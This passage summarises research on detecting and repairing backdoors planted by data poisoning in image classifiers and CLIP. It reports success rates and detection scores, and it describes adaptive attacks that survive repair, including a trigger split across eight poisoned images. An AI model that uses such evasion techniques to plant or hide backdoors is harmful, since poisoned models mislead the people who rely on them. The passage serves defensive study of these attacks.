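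With 500 trusted images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, repair cut the success rate of all six published attacks in the main test to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Three of the six were clean-label, including the label-consistent backdoor, whose success rate fell from 98% to 1%. ImageNet required 2.5% trusted data, or about 31,000 images. Lukas and Kerschbaum chose the settings by poisoning their own model with BadNets, then used the same settings against every attack, which a real defender could also do.

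Using more poisons generally made attacks harder to repair but easier to detect. The detection score is the chance that the detector ranks a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With BadNets, 5 poisons gave 69% attack success and a detection score of 0.56, while 20 poisons gave 99% and 0.80. A clean-label version needed 750 poisons to reach 60% success and had a detection score of 0.81. However, BackdoorBench found that some clean-label attacks were easier to remove when the attacker poisoned a whole class instead of half of it.

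The claim that the defences stopped all tested attacks excludes the paper's two adaptive attacks. One splits a trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned image and uses several together at test time. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 5% trusted data, but was easy to detect. The other was hard to detect and repair, but it requires control of the training process, which goes beyond data poisoning. Repair with 1% trusted data also failed against most attacks on CLIP, a much larger model, although the detector still worked well.

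Lukas and Kerschbaum tested only trigger attacks, so their results do not show whether repair would restore the correct label of a single-image attack's target. Such an attack also has no trigger for the detector to reconstruct. Some newer trigger attacks may avoid the trade-off too, as Checkerboard did against the repair methods and detectors that Yang and colleagues tried.
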